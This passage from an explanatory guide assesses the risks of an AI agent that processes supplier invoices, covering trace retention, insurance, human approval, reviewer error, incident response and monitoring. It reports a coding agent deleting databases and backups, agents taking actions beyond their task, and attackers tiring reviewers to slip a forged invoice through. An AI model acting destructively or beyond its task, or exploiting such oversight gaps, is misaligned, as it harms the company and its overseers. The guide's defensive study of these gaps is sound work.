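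If the company keeps traces for 30 days instead of a year, a thief can steal about 4,000 of them instead of 48,000. But most active suppliers send at least one invoice a month, so the smaller store still contains most of the bank account details. The shorter period mainly protects the history of prices and payments, and the details of suppliers the company no longer uses.

Restricted access is inexpensive and works well against curious colleagues. It would not have helped in the DeepSeek case, because anyone could reach the database without logging in. Restricted access can also delay urgent work. If an engineer sees a suspicious approval after the only person who can open the full trace has gone home, the payment may go out before anyone reads the trace. The company could allow emergency access that alerts a manager and requires a written reason the next day.

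A reasonable combination for the invoice company would be:

- **Before the model reads anything:** a program replaces account numbers and home addresses with codes.
- **At the monitoring service:** a list of events with codes, kept for 30 days.
- **Inside the company:** the coded text of each trace, kept for 90 days and readable by three named people.
- **For 12 months:** the list of events without any text, so that someone can still see what the agent did and when.
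- **In a dispute:** a hold that stops the deletion of the traces concerned.

The 90 days would be long enough to investigate a case like the Philadelphia tip, but not one discovered after seven months. For an older case, the investigator would have the list of events and the original invoice, which the company keeps for its accounts, but not the agent's reasoning. The company also has to apply these limits to its backups, or the deleted traces will remain there.

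### The register entry for a leak

The company's first entry for leaks covers the monitoring service, because a single mistake there could expose every supplier. The staff panel estimates the chance of such an exposure at 5% a year.

The panel estimates that an exposure before the controls are added would cost $60,000 for lawyers and investigators and $50 to contact each of the 1,500 suppliers, or $75,000. It also expects criminals to use the data to send 20 false requests to change bank details. With the phone calls from the previous section, 2% of these requests would succeed, at $18,000 each, which adds $7,200. The total is $142,200.

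With the controls, a thief would get names, amounts and order numbers but very few bank details. The panel expects such a theft to cost $46,800, made up of $30,000 for the investigation, $15,000 to contact the 300 sole traders and $1,800 in losses from five false requests.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Risk | Outsiders read the agent's traces at the monitoring service. |
| Actor and access | Anyone who finds an open database or steals a login at the service. |
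| Gain and effort | Bank details and payment histories that help with fraud. An open database may take minutes to find. |
| Cause | The service leaves its log store open or loses control of a login. |
| Path | The agent processes invoices, the logging software records them and the company exports the traces. An outsider copies them. |
| Harm | The cost of the response, fraud against suppliers or the company, and loss of confidentiality. |
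| Who is affected | The company, 1,500 suppliers and the staff named in the traces. Sole traders have the most to lose. |
| How it is noticed | A researcher or the service reports it, or someone writes to the invented supplier's email address. Possibly nobody notices. |
| What can be undone | The service can close the database, and suppliers can change accounts. Nobody can recall the copies. |
| Rating before controls | Impact 4, likelihood 3 (5% a year). Expected loss $7,110 a year. |
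| Controls | Codes replace account numbers and addresses before the model reads them. The service receives only a list of events and deletes it after 30 days. |
| Rating after controls | Impact 3, likelihood 3 (5% a year). Expected loss $2,340 a year. |
| Largest loss after controls | About $142,000 on the panel's estimates, if the export again contains full, uncoded traces and nobody notices. |
| Owner | The head of IT. |
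| Reassess when | The company changes the service, the model or the trace format, or mail arrives at the invented address. |

The controls reduce what a thief would find in the monitoring service but do not secure the service itself, so the likelihood does not change. If the program that inserts the codes takes four hours a month to maintain, at $40 an hour, it costs $1,920 a year and saves an expected $4,770.

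The residual risk is a 5% chance each year that outsiders will read a month of names, amounts and order numbers, plus any details that the program missed. The program is most likely to miss account numbers that are handwritten or in photographs. The company can test the program on 300 varied invoices with known account numbers. If it misses none, the 95% upper bound on the miss rate is about 1%, which would still allow about 40 uncoded numbers a month if the exported events included them.

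The money figures also leave out some of the harm. A joiner who works from home may have moved there to escape a violent former partner, and a single leaked address could endanger the joiner without costing the company anything. The data protection impact assessment should rate that harm separately, and the company should not accept the risk merely because $2,340 a year looks small.

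## Turning the assessment into a plan

Each entry in the risk register ends with a residual risk, such as the $2,340 a year that remains for leaks at the monitoring service. Someone at the company has to decide whether to accept each risk or spend more to lower it.

### Avoid, reduce, transfer or accept

| Choice | What the company does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid | Gives up the activity that creates the risk | It drops the plan to have the agent score its clerks. |
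| Reduce | Adds controls | A clerk phones the supplier before accepting a new bank account. |
| Transfer | Gets someone else to bear part of the cost | It buys crime insurance, and its contract makes the monitoring service pay for breaches there. |
| Accept | Carries the risk knowingly | It tolerates a few duplicate payments a month. |

Most risks need a mixture of responses. For the changed bank account, the company avoids one route to the loss by removing the agent's right to edit supplier records. It reduces the remaining risk with phone calls, insures part of it and accepts what is left. Insurance transfers only the financial loss. If the joiner's home address leaks, an insurer can pay for the letter of apology but can't make the address private again.

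The person who accepts a risk should have authority over whatever could be lost, so the finance director decides whether to accept the risk of stolen payments. Harm to the joiner is different, because no one at the company would suffer it. The GDPR partly addresses this. If a data protection impact assessment finds a high risk that the company cannot reduce, the company must consult the data protection authority before processing the data.

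US federal agencies have a similar rule about who decides. AGORA's *Memo 25-21* (2025) summarises a 2025 White House memo that requires them to appoint a chief AI officer and manage the risks of "high-impact" AI. According to National Law Review, that officer at the National Archives may waive the required safeguards only in exceptional circumstances and with a written determination.

An entry that reads "risk accepted, controls adequate" can never turn out to be wrong, so it's of little use a year later. A decision that others can check needs a prediction. For the changed bank account, the record might contain:

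- **Decision:** accept an expected loss of $2,160 a year and a largest loss of $250,000.
- **Rejected option:** a second phone call by a different clerk, at about $2,400 a year.
- **Prediction:** no more than 2% of false requests succeed.
- **Test:** the company sends itself 50 false requests during the year and reconsiders if three or more succeed.
- **Decided by:** the finance director, on a stated date. The acceptance expires after 12 months.

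If the true rate is 2%, there is only about an 8% chance that three or more of the 50 requests would succeed. If it is 10%, the chance is about 89%. The test can therefore show fairly well whether the staff panel's guess was far too low.

### What insurers cover

One AI incident can involve several insurance policies. Chubb's *AI Risk Manager Guide* lists six kinds, including cyber, crime, professional liability and directors' liability. Cyber insurance may not cover a loss caused by an agent, because many policies pay only after a "security failure" or "unauthorized access". Morgan Lewis' *When a Cyber Loss Has No Conventional Hacker* (2026) explains that an agent with valid credentials may cause a loss without either. For example, the invoice agent could approve a forged invoice without anyone breaking into the company's systems.

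The same gap affects leaks. Lowenstein Sandler's *AI Deepfakes and Coverage Drift* warns of coverage disputes when an AI tool discloses data without a "system intrusion". The company could probably claim more easily for traces stolen from the monitoring service than for the agent giving a trainee the joiner's address.

Cyber insurers often expect a crime policy to pay first for stolen payments, but without an extension, a standard crime policy may exclude payments that a criminal tricked the company into making. Cyber policies often limit this cover to $250,000 or less, according to Insurance Journal's *What to Know About Cyber-Enabled Fraud and How Insurance Can Help* (2026). The article's example policy pays up to $100,000 for fraudulent transfers, but only after the policyholder has borne $1 million in covered losses. Under that policy, the invoice company would recover nothing for its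 largest loss after controls ($250,000) and at most $100,000 for the $1.6 million diversion.

Some policies also require staff to confirm new bank details by a separate call or email, according to Insurance Journal. The company already makes these calls, but its main residual risk is that a clerk in a hurry skips one. The insurer could then refuse the claim, so the control and the insurance would fail together. Subtracting the expected insurance payment from the residual risk would wrongly assume that they fail independently.

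Some insurers are preparing to exclude AI from other policies. Verisk, whose ISO unit (unrelated to the standards body) drafts standard policy wording, has written three exclusions for general liability insurance. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) reports that they exclude various combinations of bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury from generative AI. These exclusions matter little for a stolen payment, which general liability insurance rarely covers. They could matter if the agent wrote to other firms falsely accusing a supplier of fraud. The insurer Berkley has a broader exclusion for directors' and professional liability policies, which applies to almost any use of AI. In July 2026, the Verisk vice president who helped write the three exclusions did not know how many insurers were adopting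 them.

Other insurers are adding explicit AI cover. Rosanes names CFC as one in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*, and describes a report by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) that found more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents may be in ordinary policies that neither include nor exclude it. AIUC sells insurance for agents, so it benefits if companies distrust their existing policies, but the uncertainty it describes is consistent with the lawyers' warnings.

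The company should ask its insurer, before any incident, whether the policy would pay if the agent used its own login to approve a forged invoice. The register should include the insurer's written answer.

### The cost of human approval

Human approval is the control companies most often add to an agent. Suppose the company flags 10% of its 4,000 monthly invoices and a clerk spends six minutes on each flagged invoice. The reviews take 40 hours a month. At $40 an hour, they cost $19,200 a year, so they have to prevent about eight wrong payments of average size each year to cover their cost.

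The benefit depends on how long the clerk can spend on each invoice. In a model from Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, the chance of finding an error within V minutes is:

chance of finding the error = 1 − e^(−V/κ)

Here κ is the average time it takes to find an error that is there. If κ is two minutes, a six-minute review finds 95% of errors and a two-minute review finds 63%.

Flagging more invoices can reduce safety if the clerks' total review time stays the same. Suppose 40 invoices a month are wrong, and the company flags 400 invoices, including 30 of the wrong ones. The clerks spend six minutes on each flagged invoice and catch 28 or 29 of the wrong ones. A manager then triples the number of flagged invoices to 1,200 without adding staff. These include 36 of the wrong invoices, but the clerks now have only two minutes for each and catch about 23. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026)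 makes a similar argument about coding agents and adds that every extra request tires the reviewer.

Choosing a more accurate agent does not necessarily reduce the amount of human review needed. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. At the invoice company, that would be a difference of about 38 hours a month. A company choosing between agents should therefore compare how much review each one needs as well as how often each is right.

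Some AI developers hold a similar view. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Microsoft told NIST that only high-impact or uncertain actions should go to a person, and Anthropic and Perplexity named approval fatigue as a core weakness. Google DeepMind researchers expect attackers to exploit this fatigue. For example, a forger could send the company 200 unusual but harmless invoices on Monday to tire its reviewers, then send a forged one on Tuesday.

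### How often people catch AI errors

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 80 volunteers made 960 decisions about actions that an agent proposed. In one scenario, the user wants an auditor to receive only summary totals from supplier invoices. The agent asks to send the auditor a file. The recipient and the file name look fine, but the agent built the file from the full invoice rows.

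| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact inputs to the tool as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The user's original instruction and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, linked into a statement of the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

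Most of the improvement came from showing people more information. The further gain from linking the facts could be due to chance, since the 95% interval runs from 19.7 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to 3.8 points more. Even with the best display, people approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests.

They might do worse at the invoice company. Half of the requests in the experiment were unsafe, which gave people good reason to look carefully, but only 30 of the 400 flagged invoices are wrong. People tend to miss rare things, a pattern called the prevalence effect. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found it among people labelling images. Combining several people's judgements usually reduced errors. But a majority vote misses any case that most reviewers miss, and in one study combining judgements increased the number of misses when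 only 10% of the images were of the rarer kind.

People also approve actions they never asked for. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes an experiment in which 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated agent through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond its task. Those who had to approve every action let about 40% of the seven through. Another group first set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for four types of action, such as spending money. This group let about 60% through, because it chose "ask" for 114 of its 140 rules and then usually said yes. Some of these approvals may not have been mistakes, since participants may have been happy with the extra actions. The invoice company should still use "never" for anything it has already ruled out, such as a payment to an unconfirmed account.

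People can become less careful in checking an agent's work as they get used to it. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code written by AI agents. From the first tenth of each person's reviews to the last, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and the number of comments per review fell by 22%. The approval rate for code written by people fell over the same period. The agents' code may have improved, which would justify some of the extra trust, but the study did not measure its quality directly.

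Usage data for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, follows a similar pattern. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* reports that people approve 93% of its permission requests. New users let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, rising to more than 40% by the 750th session. A high approval rate does not prove carelessness, since most requests may be harmless.

A clearer display doesn't necessarily help people judge an AI agent's work more accurately. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people and an agent that browses the web. In the first, 10 of 12 attempts to calculate the saving from annual aquarium passes ended with a wrong answer. In the third, a redesigned display helped people find errors faster, but it hardly changed their overall accuracy, and they were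 more confident when they missed an error.

Feedback is more promising. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people relied heavily on AI advice from the first trial, and relied on it less only after they learned that it had been wrong. Lijo tested the effect of understating the error rate on an AI reviewer that checked figures in business briefs. The reviewer let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs when Lijo told it that errors were ten times rarer than they were, and in none when it was given the true rate. This result may not apply to people, but it is a good reason not to tell clerks that the agent is "99% accurate" if nobody has checked that figure.

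The invoice company can give its clerks feedback by planting 20 false invoices a month among the 400 and telling them afterwards which ones they missed. The planted invoices add two hours of work and raise the share of wrong invoices from 7.5% to about 12%, which should weaken the prevalence effect. If the clerks miss five of the 20, the 95% interval for their miss rate runs from about 11% to 47%, so the company needs several months of results for a useful estimate. It must also make sure the payment system can't pay a planted invoice that someone approves.

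### A response timetable

The company can use one timetable for both of its worked cases. The times below are targets for this company, not legal limits.

| Step | Target | Wrong payment | Leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal | Start of the clock | A supplier asks where its money is. | Mail arrives at the invented supplier's address, or the monitoring service reports a breach. |
| Stop the agent | 15 minutes | Pause the agent and the payment run. | Pause the agent and the export of traces. |
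| Revoke access | 30 minutes | Suspend the agent's ledger login and block changes to supplier records. | Cancel the monitoring service's keys and any exposed passwords. |
| Preserve records | 1 hour | Stop automatic deletion, and copy the traces, emails and record changes. | Do the same, and ask the service for its access logs. |
| Recall or contain | Begin within 15 minutes | Phone the bank and ask it to recall the payment. | Have the service close the store, and ask known recipients to delete their copies. |
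| Notify | Same day, then by legal deadlines | Tell the police, the supplier and the insurer. | Tell the regulator, the people affected and the insurer. |
| Correct other systems | 1 week | Fix the ledger, tax return, forecast and supplier record. | Remove stray copies, and warn suppliers about false requests. |
| Restart | After tests pass | Start with a lower approval limit. | Start with the export switched off. |

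Two people should start immediately, one phoning the bank or the monitoring service while the other stops the agent. Stopping the agent would not stop the payments it has already approved. Staff should suspend logins instead of deleting them, since deletion could destroy evidence. The insurer may also want the traces, but under the usual 90-day limit they would be deleted before a slow claim is settled.

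Any clerk should be able to stop the agent without asking a manager. A false alarm delays about $333,000 of payments by a day, which annoys some suppliers but costs far less than a large theft. Some failures happen too quickly for anyone to stop. In April 2026, a coding agent at the software company PocketOS deleted databases and backups in nine seconds without any attacker involved, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?*. Only a backup that the agent cannot reach would help in such a case.

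### How quickly to recall a payment

The FBI's Recovery Asset Team asks banks to freeze stolen transfers. The team checks whether a case meets its criteria, then contacts the bank that received the money (IC3, *Domestic Financial Fraud Kill Chain (D-FFKC) Process*). In 2025, it handled 3,900 cases involving $1.16 billion and froze $679 million, or 58%, according to Security Point Break (2026).

That percentage covers only cases the team took on, and a frozen payment has not yet gone back to its owner. The average case involved about $297,000, far more than the $18,000 in the company's typical scenario. The figures do not measure how the chance of recovery falls with each hour.

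Other official guidance does support acting fast. FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crime unit, has said it recovers more when victims report a stolen transfer within 24 hours. The FBI's process for international transfers has required a report within 72 hours and a transfer of at least $50,000. The packaging supplier's three stolen payments of $6,000 would fail both conditions, because each is too small and the supplier notices them only at the end of the month.

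Detection is therefore the slowest part of the company's response. The day after the first payment to a new account, a clerk could phone the supplier, again on the old number, and ask whether the money arrived. With 30 changes a month, these calls would take another five hours a month. They would also give the company a second chance when somebody skipped the first call.

### Reporting deadlines

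| Rule | Who reports | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 33 | The company | The data protection authority | Within 72 hours of becoming aware of a personal data breach, where feasible, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk |
| GDPR, Article 33 | The monitoring service | The company | Without undue delay |
| GDPR, Article 34 | The company | The people affected | Without undue delay, if the risk to them is high |
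| AI Act, Article 73 | The provider of a high-risk system | The market surveillance authority | Within 15 days of becoming aware of a serious incident, 10 days for a death, and 2 days for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure |

The AI Act's reporting periods are maximums, because the provider must report as soon as it establishes that its system probably caused the incident. They would affect the invoice company only if the clerk score or a similar use made its agent high-risk. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extending the GDPR's reporting deadline from 72 to 96 hours and requiring a report only when the risk is high, so the company should check which version is in force.

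The GDPR's 72-hour deadline for reporting a personal data breach includes weekends. The company should not wait until its investigation is complete, since the GDPR allows it to send details in stages. The company also depends on the monitoring service to tell it about a breach promptly. The GDPR requires the service to do so "without undue delay", which is vague, so the contract should set a limit such as 24 hours.

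A payment to a forger does not by itself trigger any of these duties. It might if the forger got the details for a convincing request from the company's own traces, because the payment would then be the first sign of a leak. Whoever investigates a forged change of bank details should therefore always ask where the forger got the information.

### Monitoring after release

A timetable cannot start until someone notices the problem, and the false tip to the Philadelphia police went unnoticed for 72 days. NIST's March 2026 report AI 800-4, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), examined how organisations monitor AI systems in use. It drew on 87 papers and three workshops, with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies.

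The report found no trusted standards for monitoring methods and tools. Participants often did not know what to measure, and some did not know what their organisation would do after it detected an anomaly. Other problems included logs scattered across many systems, a lack of correct answers to compare outputs with, and difficulty noticing when performance declines. The report collects opinions and published work, so it does not show how common each problem is.

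The invoice company can solve several of these problems more easily than most organisations. It eventually learns many of the correct answers from supplier statements. If every invoice carries the same reference number in the mailbox log, the trace, the ledger and the bank file, an investigator can follow it through all four. The response timetable also sets out what happens after an alarm.

To notice a decline, the company needs to decide in advance how many errors will trigger an investigation. Suppose the agent normally gets 1% of invoices wrong. A clerk who checks a random 200 each month should then find about two errors. If the company investigates whenever there are six or more, it will have a false alarm about once every five years. If the error rate triples to 3%, each month's check has a slightly better than even chance of triggering an investigation. A threshold of four would catch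 the change sooner but cause a false alarm about every seven months.

Some changes should trigger a reassessment without waiting for errors.

| Trigger | What it can change | Minimum work |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | Error rates and resistance to attacks, for better or worse | Repeat the invoice and attack tests on a copy of the system. |
| New tool | The harm the agent is able to do | Write scenarios for each new harmful result. |
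| New permission or higher limit | The size of a loss | Recalculate the largest loss before the change. |
| New connected system | How far an error spreads | Extend the map of connections. |
| Incident or near miss | The estimated likelihood and confidence in the controls | Compare what happened with the written scenario and correct the rating. |

The company can easily miss the first trigger if a vendor replaces the model without telling its customers. Workshop participants also described trouble keeping up with vendors' rapid releases. The company's contract should require notice of a new version, or let the company keep the old one until it has finished testing.

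### Are assessments just paperwork?

Critics argue that organisations complete assessments to satisfy a rule and then do what they had already planned. Some of the best evidence comes from New York City, where, since July 2023, Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated hiring or promotion tools to publish yearly audits for racial and sex bias.

*Null Compliance* (2024) checked 391 employers and found 18 published audits and 13 of the required notices to applicants. Employers largely decide for themselves whether a tool influences hiring enough for the law to apply, so an outsider can't tell whether an employer with no published audit broke the law or didn't need one.

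Enforcement of New York City's AI hiring law was also "ineffective", according to a December 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller described in DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the city's enforcement agency had found one possible breach among 32 companies, while the Comptroller's team found 17.

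The US government has had similar trouble with its own systems. Its agencies had until 3 April 2026 to add safeguards to high-impact AI or stop using it. FedScoop asked 28 agencies about their progress. Some had complied, some still had work to finish, others had reclassified systems so that the requirements no longer applied, and a few appeared to have missed the deadline entirely. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory* counts 445 high-impact systems among 3,611, and about seven in ten agencies had published nothing on any given safeguard. A blank entry may mean that an agency has the safeguard but did not report it.

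These numbers mostly measure whether organisations produced documents, which is easier to count than whether the documents changed a decision. There is some evidence of changed decisions in New York. Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reports that the audit law led some employers to avoid automated hiring tools even without enforcement. Whether applicants benefited depends on how fairly those employers hired without the tools.

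Defenders of assessments also point to public trust. The Federation of American Scientists argues that guidance on risk assessments and inventories plays an outsized role in building trust in government AI. But an agency could win trust with a document that changed nothing, so this is a weak answer to the critics. A better answer is that enforcement failed in New York. The Comptroller's team could identify 17 possible breaches only because the law had set out what employers must do. The enforcement failure explains why so few audits appeared, but it does not show that more audits would have made hiring fairer.

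The invoice company can check whether the criticism applies to it by recording every decision that the assessment changed. So far, the company has removed the agent's permission to create orders and edit supplier records, and has greatly reduced the data that the monitoring service receives. If next year's assessment changes nothing, the controls may be working, and tests with planted invoices and false bank requests would give some evidence of that. If the controls fail those tests and the company still changes nothing, the criticism applies to its assessment.
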